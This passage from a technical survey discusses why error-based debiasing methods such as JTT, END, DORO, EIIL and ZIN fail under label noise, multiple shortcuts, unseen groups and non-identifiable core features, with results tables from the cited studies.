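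The result depends on the restriction to weighted votes. Long and Servedio point to other boosting algorithms, which arrange their base classifiers in a branching program and provably tolerate this noise. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to linear separators rather than to the loss or the algorithm.

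The theorem therefore does not apply directly to JTT, which trains a neural network and does not combine classifiers by voting. JTT also caps the weight of a mislabeled example at $\lambda$, whereas AdaBoost can keep raising it. Last-layer retraining is closer to the theorem's setting because it fits a linear classifier to fixed features with a convex loss. Wrong labels could harm such a classifier even without upweighting. However, the theorem proves only that a bad dataset exists for each loss, not that real features resemble it.

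### Group robustness with 10% to 30% wrong labels

Oh and colleagues tested how label noise affects group robustness by randomly flipping class labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy. SSA uses group-labeled validation data to train a model that predicts the groups of the training examples. END is their own method.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
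| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| | SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| | SSA | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
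| | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

With 10% noise, JTT is already worse than ERM on Waterbirds. With 30%, its average accuracy there is 10.7%, far below the 50% of random guessing. The network has learned to predict the wrong class, as expected from the weights in the 10,000-example calculation.

The threshold is only a rough guide. Oh and colleagues used an upweight factor of 50, well above the threshold of 9 for 10% noise, but JTT's average accuracy at that noise rate was still 67.0% on Waterbirds and 81.0% on CelebA. They kept the version of each model with the best worst-group validation accuracy, which may have favored versions from before the wrong labels dominated training.

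JTT's settings also came from earlier work instead of being tuned for each noise rate. A search that included upweight factors close to 1 should have found a model about as good as ERM, so the collapse shows what happens when someone reuses settings from clean data. Even with better tuning, JTT might no longer have an advantage over ERM.

Learning from Failure collapsed on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. It used the same $q$ on both datasets, so $q$ cannot explain the difference.

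### Selecting uncertain examples instead of errors

END (entropy-based debiasing) keeps JTT's two rounds but selects the examples about which the first model is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

which does not involve the label. Suppose the first model is 98% sure that a picture shows a landbird, but the label is "waterbird". The loss is 3.91 and the entropy only 0.10. For a waterbird on land to which the model gives a 40% probability of being a waterbird, the loss is 0.92 and the entropy 0.67. Selecting by loss would pick the mislabeled image first, while selecting by entropy would pick the minority image.

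This fails if the model memorizes wrong labels or is confidently wrong about minority examples. END makes several changes to the first model to prevent both:

1. Train it with the loss $2-2p$, where $p$ is the probability of the labeled class. This loss is never more than 2, so wrong labels have less influence than under cross-entropy.
2. Add a penalty on overconfident predictions.
3. Add random noise to the training updates, save the network at regular intervals, and average the saved versions' predictions.
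4. Select the examples with unusually high entropy, add extra copies of them to the training set, and train a second network on it in the ordinary way.

With 30% noise on Waterbirds, minority examples made up as much as 30% of the selected set, compared with 5% of the training data. Selecting by entropy accounts for most of the gain over JTT. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 71.6% with neither the special loss nor the penalty. Adding only the special loss lowered it to 57.0%, and adding only the penalty lowered it to 45.9%. On CelebA, the special loss alone gave 75.7%, close to the full method's 77.8%.

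Oh and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, selecting high-loss examples mostly finds mislabeled ones. Among the share $\theta$ of examples with the highest loss, at least about $\min(1,\eta/\theta)$ are mislabeled. With 10% noise ($\eta=0.1$), almost all of the top tenth would be mislabeled, and about half of the top fifth. But the model assumes many independent, informative features, so a linear classifier almost always predicts the true class. It therefore leaves out the minority errors that a strong shortcut causes.

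The flipped labels in these experiments are also easier to handle than many real labeling errors, because they are equally common among clear and ambiguous images. People mislabel ambiguous images more often, and a model's predictions on those images would also be uncertain, so selecting examples by entropy might pick up more wrong labels in practice.

One experiment with END uses naturally noisy data to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein, since the measurements vary with laboratory conditions. On the Davis dataset, the worst group's mean squared error was 0.860 with ordinary training and 1.196 after oversampling the 500 examples with the highest loss. It was 0.785 with a version of END, but this improvement over ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs.

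### Correcting the labels before refitting the last layer

A loss that tolerates noise does not solve the problem by itself. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, point out that a robust first model still disagrees with the wrong labels, and rightly so, which puts them in the error set. They correct the labels first:

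1. Compute the network's features for every held-out example.
2. Find each example's $k$ nearest neighbors in feature space.
3. Replace its label with the most common label among those neighbors.
4. Run an existing last-layer method on the corrected labels.

If 20% of labels are wrong and an example has 11 neighbors of its own true class, the majority vote of their labels is wrong about 1.2% of the time. This rises to 7.8% when 30% of labels are wrong, so higher noise requires more neighbors.

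Stromberg and colleagues tested this with RAD-UW, which upweights the errors of a heavily penalized linear model, and with the misclassification version of SELF. They compared both with group reweighting, which used correct background or gender labels but the same noisy class labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
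| Waterbirds | SELF | 92.83% | 7.58% | 1.38% | 0.66% |
| | SELF, corrected labels | 92.65% | 89.55% | 88.24% | 82.44% |
| | RAD-UW | 91.23% | 79.33% | 50.74% | 19.52% |
| | RAD-UW, corrected labels | 90.92% | 90.72% | 89.93% | 86.90% |
| | Group reweighting | 91.60% | 90.90% | 88.25% | 84.78% |
| CelebA | SELF | 83.48% | 60.48% | 59.99% | 60.71% |
| | SELF, corrected labels | 83.48% | 72.96% | 75.77% | 73.98% |
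| | RAD-UW | 83.89% | 81.80% | 0% | 0% |
| | RAD-UW, corrected labels | 83.89% | 83.20% | 82.29% | 79.5% |
| | Group reweighting | 86.67% | 84.58% | 82.74% | 82.08% |

SELF performs very poorly on Waterbirds with only 10% label noise because it adjusts the last layer using only the highest-loss examples, most of which are mislabeled. RAD-UW also trains on all the other examples, which makes it more robust at that noise rate. On CivilComments with 30% noise, label correction raised RAD-UW's accuracy from 54.36% to 78.56%.

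Label correction could also remove information about the minority. If the features of a waterbird on land lie among those of landbirds, its neighbors' majority label will replace its correct one. The small drop in performance on noise-free Waterbirds suggests that this was rare. On Colored MNIST, where each class forms several separate clusters, using too many neighbors did lower the accuracy of the corrected labels.

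Stromberg and colleagues tested RAD-UW under easier conditions than those used for END. They computed the features with a network trained on clean labels and tuned their methods on a clean half of the validation set. They copied END's results from Oh and colleagues, who trained whole networks on noisy labels. RAD-UW's lead over END on Waterbirds at 30% noise (86.90% compared with 81.8%) therefore does not show that correcting labels works better than selecting by uncertainty.

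### Ignoring the highest losses

Distributionally robust optimization without group labels has the same weakness, since it upweights the examples with the highest loss. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR DRO and Hashimoto and colleagues' chi-square version were both less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training.

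Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, both DRO methods did well and were stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels changed ERM's accuracy only slightly but made both DRO methods unstable again and much less accurate.

Their method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. In the earlier CVaR example with ten losses, DORO with $\epsilon=0.1$ drops the highest loss, 3.0, which lowers the objective from 2.5 to 1.56 with $\alpha$ still at 0.2. Zhai and colleagues report better accuracy and stability than DRO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments.

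This works if mislabeled examples have higher losses than minority examples. If the losses overlap, DORO also discards some of the examples it should protect. The user has to guess $\epsilon$. It should be at least the true noise rate, but a higher value discards more minority examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and that its filter can fail even to estimate an average from data with outliers.

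### Using clean data to set the weights

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, do not use errors to set the weights at all. Their method, GSR, trains a network on 90% of the training set, then refits its last layer on the other 10% while adjusting the weight of each held-out example. It chooses the weights by their effect on a separate *target set* with correct class and group labels. If $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ of the target set, raising the weight $w_i$ of example $i$ changes it at the rate

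$$\frac{dL_g}{dw_i}=-\nabla L_g^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's own loss, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, and all derivatives are with respect to the last layer's parameters. This is an *influence function*. GSR lowers the weight of an example if more weight would raise the target loss, paying most attention to the groups with the highest loss. It then refits the layer and repeats the process 50 or 100 times.

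When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out class labels, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, their method gave almost all mislabeled minority examples a weight near zero, whereas an error-based method would have given many of them extra weight.

However, GSR needs a lot of clean data. It uses half of the standard validation set as the target set and the other half for tuning. In total, it uses about 1,200 clean, group-labeled images to set the weights of 479 others on Waterbirds, and about 19,900 to set the weights of 16,277 on CelebA. Deep feature reweighting fits the last layer directly on such a validation set, so wrong labels in the held-out training data could not affect its last layer. Without label noise, the two methods have the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (92.9%), and GSR is 1.3 points lower on CelebA. GSR is 3.8 points higher on MultiNLI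 and 1.6 points higher on CivilComments, so the additional data are most useful on the language tasks.

### Wrong group labels

Group labels can also be wrong, which harms the methods that rely on them. In their earlier work on RAD-UW, Stromberg and colleagues analyzed a case with two equally common classes and two equally small minority groups, each with a true share $\pi$ of the data. If a fraction $p$ of the attribute labels (such as "land" or "water") is wrong, the apparent share of each minority group is

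$$\pi'=(1-p)\,\pi+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right).$$

With $\pi=2\%$ and $p=10\%$, each minority group's apparent share is 6.6%, and nearly three quarters of the examples labeled as minority really come from the majority. Subsampling the apparent groups to equal size then gives each true minority group only about 7% of the data instead of 25%. Under further assumptions about the features, Stromberg and colleagues prove that subsampling and reweighting by group have the same worst-group accuracy, which falls to ERM's as $p$ approaches 50%.

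Error-based methods do not use group labels in training, so errors in the training set's group labels cannot affect which examples enter their error sets. On several datasets, RAD-UW did better than the methods that train on group labels once 5% of those labels were wrong. The class labels were correct in these experiments, and so were the group labels used for tuning.

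## When correct labels still do not let errors reveal the group

Error-based methods can fail even when every class label is correct. They need a first model that learns one unwanted shortcut well before it learns the task, and training data with some examples on which the shortcut fails. Several experiments each remove one of these conditions.

### A shortcut almost as hard as the task

Nam and colleagues found that a shortcut does no harm if it is harder to learn than the task. A very easy shortcut does harm, but an early model's mistakes show where it fails. A shortcut of intermediate difficulty can lower accuracy while those mistakes show less clearly where it fails. Qiu, Kuang and Goel studied this middle range in *Complexity Matters*, using artificial data in which they could set the difficulty of both the shortcut and the task feature.

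Each input is a list of numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is a function of one part of the list (the core feature), and the shortcut is a simpler function of another part. The remaining numbers are irrelevant. The shortcut equals the label in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, so $\lambda=0.9$ means that 10% of the examples are bias-conflicting.

They used two kinds of function. The *parity* of $d$ numbers is their product. A network that uses all but one of the numbers does no better than guessing, so partial knowledge of a parity is useless. A *staircase* function is the sign of

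$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d.$$

Knowing part of the input helps here. With $d=3$, $x_1$ alone gives the right answer for six of the eight possible inputs. A network can start with $x_1$ and improve step by step, which Qiu, Kuang and Goel consider closer to how networks learn from real data.

With parities, the shortcut and the core feature come in separate phases. If the shortcut uses $s$ of the $n$ numbers and the core feature uses $c$, the initial pull towards the shortcut is larger by a factor of roughly

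$$(2\lambda-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2}.$$

Making the core feature two numbers longer therefore multiplies the difference by about $n$. In one experiment, the shortcut used four numbers and the core feature used ten. The network learned the shortcut first and the core feature much later, so for a long period its mistakes were mostly on bias-conflicting examples.

Learning the shortcut also slows down the learning of the core feature. The best prediction from the shortcut alone gives a probability of $\lambda$ to the class it indicates. A bias-aligned example then pushes the network towards the core feature with a strength of only $1-\lambda$, and a bias-conflicting one with a strength of $\lambda$. Weighted by their shares of the data, these add up to $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with $1/2$ if the two features were unrelated. The push is therefore smaller by a factor of

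$$4\lambda(1-\lambda),$$

which is 0.36 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.04 at $\lambda=0.99$. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network still learned the core feature in the end. With a limited dataset, the delay led to lower final accuracy. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning substantially.

With staircase functions, the network learns both features at the same time. An early model classifies some bias-conflicting examples correctly because it has learned part of the core feature. It also misclassifies some bias-aligned examples because it has not fully learned either feature. As a result, no stopping point gives an error set made up mainly of minority-group examples.

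Qiu, Kuang and Goel tested this on two difficult datasets. In "hard staircase", the shortcut uses ten numbers and the core feature fourteen, with $\lambda=0.9$ and 60,000 examples. In "hard domino", each image consists of two photographs, one of a cat or dog and one of a car or truck. The task is to identify the animal, and the vehicle is the shortcut, with $\lambda=0.95$. After each epoch of training the first model, they compared the minority group inferred by JTT and SPARE with the true one, using the Jaccard score (the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one). The score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch on both datasets.

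Upweighting an error set can help even when its Jaccard score is below 0.5. JTT's error set on Waterbirds scores only about 0.31, yet upweighting it raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. Accuracy after retraining is better evidence than this score. The table gives the average accuracy over the groups, converted from the correlations that Qiu, Kuang and Goel report.

| Training | Hard staircase | Hard domino |
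|---|---|---|
| On data without the correlation | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training on the biased data | 78.0% | 68.8% |
| Four debiasing methods | 34.5% to 64.0% | 39.0% to 57.5% |
| New last layer fitted on group-balanced data | 81.0% | 77.5% |

All four methods did worse than ordinary training on both datasets. Some fell below 50%, so their second models did worse than random guessing. Even with the best inferred group from any epoch, worst-group accuracy after retraining was only 42% on hard staircase and 53% on hard domino. Refitting the last layer with true group labels did help, so the first network had learned useful core features. The debiasing methods lacked a reliable way to tell which examples belonged to the minority.

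These datasets are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in practice. Most experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA start from pretrained networks. In the same study, pretrained networks relied much less on shortcuts of any difficulty than networks trained from scratch. But a developer with a new dataset usually doesn't know how difficult its shortcuts are.

### Two shortcuts at once

Even an easy shortcut causes trouble when the data contain another one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces the UrbanCars dataset to study this case. Each image shows a car in the center against a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban cars usually appear in front of an alley or a crosswalk, next to a fireplug or a stop sign. Country cars usually appear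 on a forest or field road, next to a cow or a horse.

Each shortcut predicts the correct label for 95% of the training images in each class, and the two fail independently. Of the 8,000 training images, 7,220 have the usual background and object, 380 have only an unusual background, 380 have only an unusual object, and 20 have an unusual background and an unusual object. The classes are equally large, so class balancing cannot help.

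The next table shows how far accuracy falls, in percentage points, when one or both shortcuts fail. The first column of figures gives average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training data. EIIL, explained below, also uses a first model to divide the training set. The number of epochs refers to the first model's training.

| Method | Average accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
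|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, two epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

After one epoch, JTT reduces the drop for unusual backgrounds but increases the one for unusual objects. After two epochs, it does the opposite. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

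They explain the reversal by what the first model has learned after each epoch. They compared its urban-or-country predictions on balanced validation images with the true category of the background, the object and the car. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time, the object 60.6% and the car 55.2%. After two epochs, the predictions matched the background and the object each about 71% of the time, and the car 63.4%. The mistakes after one epoch therefore mostly indicate unusual backgrounds, while those after two epochs contain more information about unusual objects.

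Upweighting errors can fix one shortcut and leave the other in place. A first model that used only the background would misclassify the 400 images with an unusual background. An upweight factor of 19 would give them the same total weight as the other 7,600, so the background would no longer predict the class. But 95% of the images in each set have the usual object, so the object would predict the class just as well as before. A network trained with these weights may rely more on the object because the background no longer helps.

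The error-based methods still helped. Subtracting the drops from the average accuracies gives an accuracy of 28.4% for ERM when both shortcuts fail, compared with 55.8% for JTT after one epoch and 42.5% after two. JTT therefore helped most where ERM was worst, but it lowered accuracy in one of the intermediate cases, which worst-group accuracy alone would not show. Li and colleagues also chose the final model's stopping epoch using validation labels for both shortcuts, which someone who knew about only one shortcut would not have.

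Group DRO has the same problem when it is given perfect labels for only one shortcut. With only the background labels, its drop for unusual objects was 26.9 points, compared with 11.3 for ERM. With only the object labels, its drop for unusual backgrounds was 31.4 points, compared with 15.4 for ERM. With both sets of labels, the drops were 10.9 points for backgrounds, 3.6 for objects and 16.4 for both together. The problem therefore comes from correcting for an incomplete list of shortcuts, whether the list comes from people or from a model's mistakes.

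Even very familiar datasets can contain unknown shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet have a watermark with Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They report that JTT and Learning from Failure made at least one shortcut worse on ImageNet too, but the evidence is much weaker there. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 32 points with JTT and 30 points with ERM, a difference of one of the class's 50 images.

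One remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, requires knowing which kinds of shortcut to expect, but not labeling them in individual images. It edits the training images in several ways, such as swapping backgrounds or objects between classes, and trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another classifier sets the weight of each layer for each new image. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by only 5.9 points when both shortcuts failed. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), researchers still lacked a theory of when reducing one shortcut strengthens another.

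### Groups that never appear in training

UrbanCars has only 20 images on which both shortcuts fail. If it had none, no upweight factor could help, because there would be no such images to upweight. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) creates such a case with photographs of a robotic arm holding a colored object. The task is to name the object's shape. In training, each shape appears in only two to five of the six colors, while the test set contains every shape in every color equally often. For example, a network might see red cubes and blue spheres in training, but see blue cubes only in the test.

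The validation set is missing the same combinations as the training set, so its group labels cannot help anyone choose a model that handles them. JTT therefore loses the advantage it normally gets from tuning. The table gives the average accuracy over all combinations.

| Method | 2 colors per shape | 3 colors | 4 colors | 5 colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of test images with a combination seen in training* | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
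| ERM | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| Logit correction | 31.3% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 94.6% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

The accuracy of ERM, JTT and group DRO stays close to the share of combinations that the network has seen, as we would expect if it gets nearly all of the seen combinations right and nearly all of the unseen ones wrong. JTT makes no difference because it can upweight only training images, and none of those show a missing combination.

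Like Learning from Failure, logit correction trains a biased network alongside the main one, but it uses the biased network's predictions to adjust the main network's scores. It helped only when a single color per shape was missing. Tsirigotis and colleagues write that no existing method exceeded the share of seen combinations, but the 94.6% result contradicts this.

Their own method, uLA, begins by training a network on the images without any class labels. A linear classifier fitted to the resulting features serves as the biased model. A second network, which starts from the same features, then learns with adjusted scores:

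$$p(y\mid x)\propto \exp\!\big(h_y(x)+\eta\,\log \hat p(y\mid \hat y_{\text{bias}})\big),$$

where $h_y(x)$ is its score for class $y$, $\hat y_{\text{bias}}$ is the biased model's prediction, and $\hat p$ is how often class $y$ occurs with that prediction in the training data. The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose that of the objects the biased model predicts to be spheres, 90% are spheres and 5% are cubes. With $\eta=1$, the adjustment adds $-0.1$ to the score for "sphere" and $-3.0$ to the score for "cube". The network then classifies a cube in this set correctly only if its own score for "cube" exceeds its score for "sphere" by at least 2.9. At test time, the adjustment is removed and the network uses only its own scores. This is similar to the product of experts used in language tasks.

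On the robotic-arm images, however, Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's improvement over ERM to the initial training without labels, not to the adjustment. They compared uLA with a version that used the true colors, and the large difference showed that the biased model had not identified the colors well. Unlike a first model's mistakes, features that represent shape and color separately can help with a new combination of the two.

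JTT's gain over ERM on Waterbirds-100%, where every training bird is on its usual background, does not contradict this. The first model still misclassified some of these training images, and upweighting them may have led the second model to use more of the bird's features.

### Groups that are hard without a shortcut

A model can also do badly on a group because the group's examples are difficult. Suppose 10% of the photographs in a dataset show very small objects, and such photographs are equally common in both classes. An early model misclassifies 30% of these photographs and 5% of the others. Photographs of small objects then make up 40% of the error set, four times their share of the data.

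The error set therefore helps identify the group, but upweighting it cannot weaken a misleading link as it does on Waterbirds, because object size is unrelated to the class in this example. Extra weight can help only if the network learns finer details from the small objects instead of memorizing them. An upweight factor of 6 raises the group's share of the total weight from 10% to 18%, but all of the increase goes to the 30% of small objects that the first model got wrong.

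In real data, shortcuts and difficulty often occur together. Qiu, Kuang and Goel point out that removing a negation from a MultiNLI sentence can change its meaning and therefore the correct label, so negation is not simply a shortcut. They add that people find some examples in MultiNLI and CivilComments ambiguous. A first model will make mistakes on ambiguous examples from every group, which fits the low precision of JTT's error set on MultiNLI. Qiu, Kuang and Goel also tested JTT, SPARE and two methods that rank examples by loss or disagreement, and the groups these methods inferred matched the true groups poorly on all the real datasets.

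### Environment inference

The failures so far involve particular methods and datasets. Research on *invariant learning* gives the clearest answer to whether any method could infer the groups from inputs and class labels alone. Invariant learning trains a model on data from several *environments*, such as hospitals or time periods. A shortcut's reliability may differ between environments, while that of the core features stays the same, so a model can look for features whose relation to the label is stable.

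Invariant learning normally requires a label that says which environment each example comes from. Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, replaced these labels with a guess. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the relation between the reference model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them.
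3. Train a new model that has to rely on features with the same relation to the label in both environments.

In practice, step 2 gives each example a probability of belonging to the first environment and optimizes these probabilities, as *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes. If the reference model uses only the shortcut, the most extreme division puts the examples it classifies correctly in one environment and its mistakes in the other. EIIL thus uses much the same information as JTT, but treats the mistakes as a separate environment instead of upweighting them.

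EIIL has the same weakness. Creager and colleagues tested it on a two-class version of Colored MNIST in which they could vary how often the label doesn't match the digit's shape. In the standard version, this happens for 25% of the images, and color predicts the label better than shape does. The reference model relied on color, and EIIL did better than a method that had the true environment labels. When the rate was below 10%, shape predicted the label better than color did. Ordinary training worked well, but EIIL failed. Its reference model relied on shape, so its division of the data made shape look unstable, and the final model learned not to use shape.

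The reference model doesn't have to ignore the core feature completely, since EIIL also helped on Waterbirds. But Creager and colleagues leave open how to choose a good reference model in general.

### Why pooled data cannot identify the core feature

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this difficulty is not specific to EIIL. For example, suppose shape and color each predict which of two equally common classes an example belongs to. Shape, the core feature, is wrong for 20% of the examples in each environment. Color, the shortcut, is wrong for 10% in the first environment and 30% in the second. The errors of the two features are independent, and each environment supplies half of the data.

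| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features right | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only shape right | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Only color right | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Neither right | 2% | 6% | 4% |

In the pooled column, shape and color are each wrong for 20% of the examples, and swapping their names changes nothing. The data could have the same distribution if color were the core feature and shape the shortcut. An algorithm that receives only the pooled examples must therefore treat both cases alike, so it will choose the wrong feature in at least one of them. More pooled data would not help, because the table already assumes an unlimited amount.

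The two features don't need to be equally accurate. In Lin and colleagues' example, one feature is right for 75% of the pooled examples and the other for 85%. The first could be the core feature, with the second right for 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. Or the second could be the core feature, with the first right for 80% in one environment and 70% in the other. The pooled data are the same in both cases. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative exists very generally. When data contain a shortcut, a different set of core features, which includes part of the shortcut, can produce the same distribution of inputs and labels.

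They then built both cases as image datasets. In CMNIST, shape is the core feature and color is the shortcut, and in MCOLOR the roles are reversed. In both datasets, the pooled training data have the same relation between shape, color and label. In the test data, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST | MCOLOR |
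|---|---|---|---|
| ERM using only the core feature | not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

No method without environment labels does well on both datasets. EIIL relies on shape in both, which gives it 67.2% on CMNIST but 17.8% on MCOLOR. Testing only on CMNIST would make EIIL look successful, and testing only on MCOLOR would make ordinary training (ERM) look safe. Learning from Failure, like ERM, relies mostly on color. The labels that disagree with both features may have distorted its weights, much as wrong labels do.

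The result is less discouraging for datasets such as Waterbirds, where the bird always determines the label and the background predicts the wrong label for 5% of the images. A learner that assumed the core feature is never wrong could rule out the background. The difficulty there is that the network is biased toward the background and has few examples that contradict it. But the assumption that the core feature is never wrong fails when the labels are noisy or ambiguous, and it doesn't help when every training bird is on its usual background, because both features then always predict the right label.

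### What breaks the tie

Error-based methods choose between the two explanations by assuming the first model relies on the shortcut. Suppose color is easier to learn than shape, and an early model uses only color. Its error set contains the 20% of pooled examples for which color is wrong. An upweight factor of 4 gives these as much total weight as the other 80%, so color no longer predicts the class. Shape is still right for 80% of the examples, so the second model will use shape.

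This is the desired result if color is the shortcut, but if shape is the shortcut, the same calculation on the same data removes the core feature and leaves the unreliable one. The assumption is therefore correct only when the first model learns the unwanted feature first. This holds for backgrounds and birds, but neither the size nor the content of the error set can confirm it for a new dataset. CivilComments may be a real dataset where the assumption fails, since worst-group accuracy falls during training.

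Methods that use no group labels at all, such as SPARE and XRM, rely on a similar assumption, since someone still has to decide that the feature the network prefers is the unwanted one.

Liu and colleagues tune on a group-labeled validation set, and its groups determine which attribute is unwanted. If the groups combine the class with color, a model that uses only color will fail on every group where color predicts the wrong class, so the tuning search would reject it. If the groups combined the class with shape instead, the same search would reject a model that used only shape.

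Lin and colleagues look for information that is cheaper to collect. Many datasets record when or where each example was made, such as the time of a measurement or the coordinates of a satellite image. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that uses this extra information $z$ to divide the examples among $K$ environments. It adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big].$$

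Here $\Phi$ is the part of the network that computes the features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted only to environment $k$. $R_k$ is the part of the average loss that comes from environment $k$. The penalty is large if separate classifiers would do much better than the shared one. ZIN chooses the division that makes the penalty as large as possible, while training the features and the shared classifier to keep the total small.

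In the example with shape and color, suppose the first environment's data come from one year and the second's from the next. A single classifier that uses only color would give its prediction a probability of 80% in both years. Separate color classifiers for each year would give 90% in the first and 70% in the second, which lowers the average cross-entropy by about 0.03. For shape, the best probability is 80% in both years, so the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore applies to color but not shape, and a large enough coefficient would make the network use shape.

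The extra information has to be related to how reliable color is. If the year were not, both years would look the same and the tie would remain. If the reliability of shape also changed from year to year, the penalty would count against shape as well. The division into environments must also depend on $z$. If it could depend freely on the inputs and labels, ZIN could put all the examples for which shape is wrong into one environment, which would make shape look completely unstable. Lin and colleagues derive conditions on $z$ under which their method identifies the core features, and show that it fails when these conditions do not hold.

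Edits that leave the label unchanged are another source of information. *Peel, Don't Whack* gives replacing a background, removing a watermark and rewriting an irrelevant phrase as examples. Someone who changes the background of a bird photograph and keeps the label "waterbird" is saying that the background is not a core feature. Generative models can now produce many of these edits, but a person still has to suspect the shortcut first. Any collection of edits also covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.
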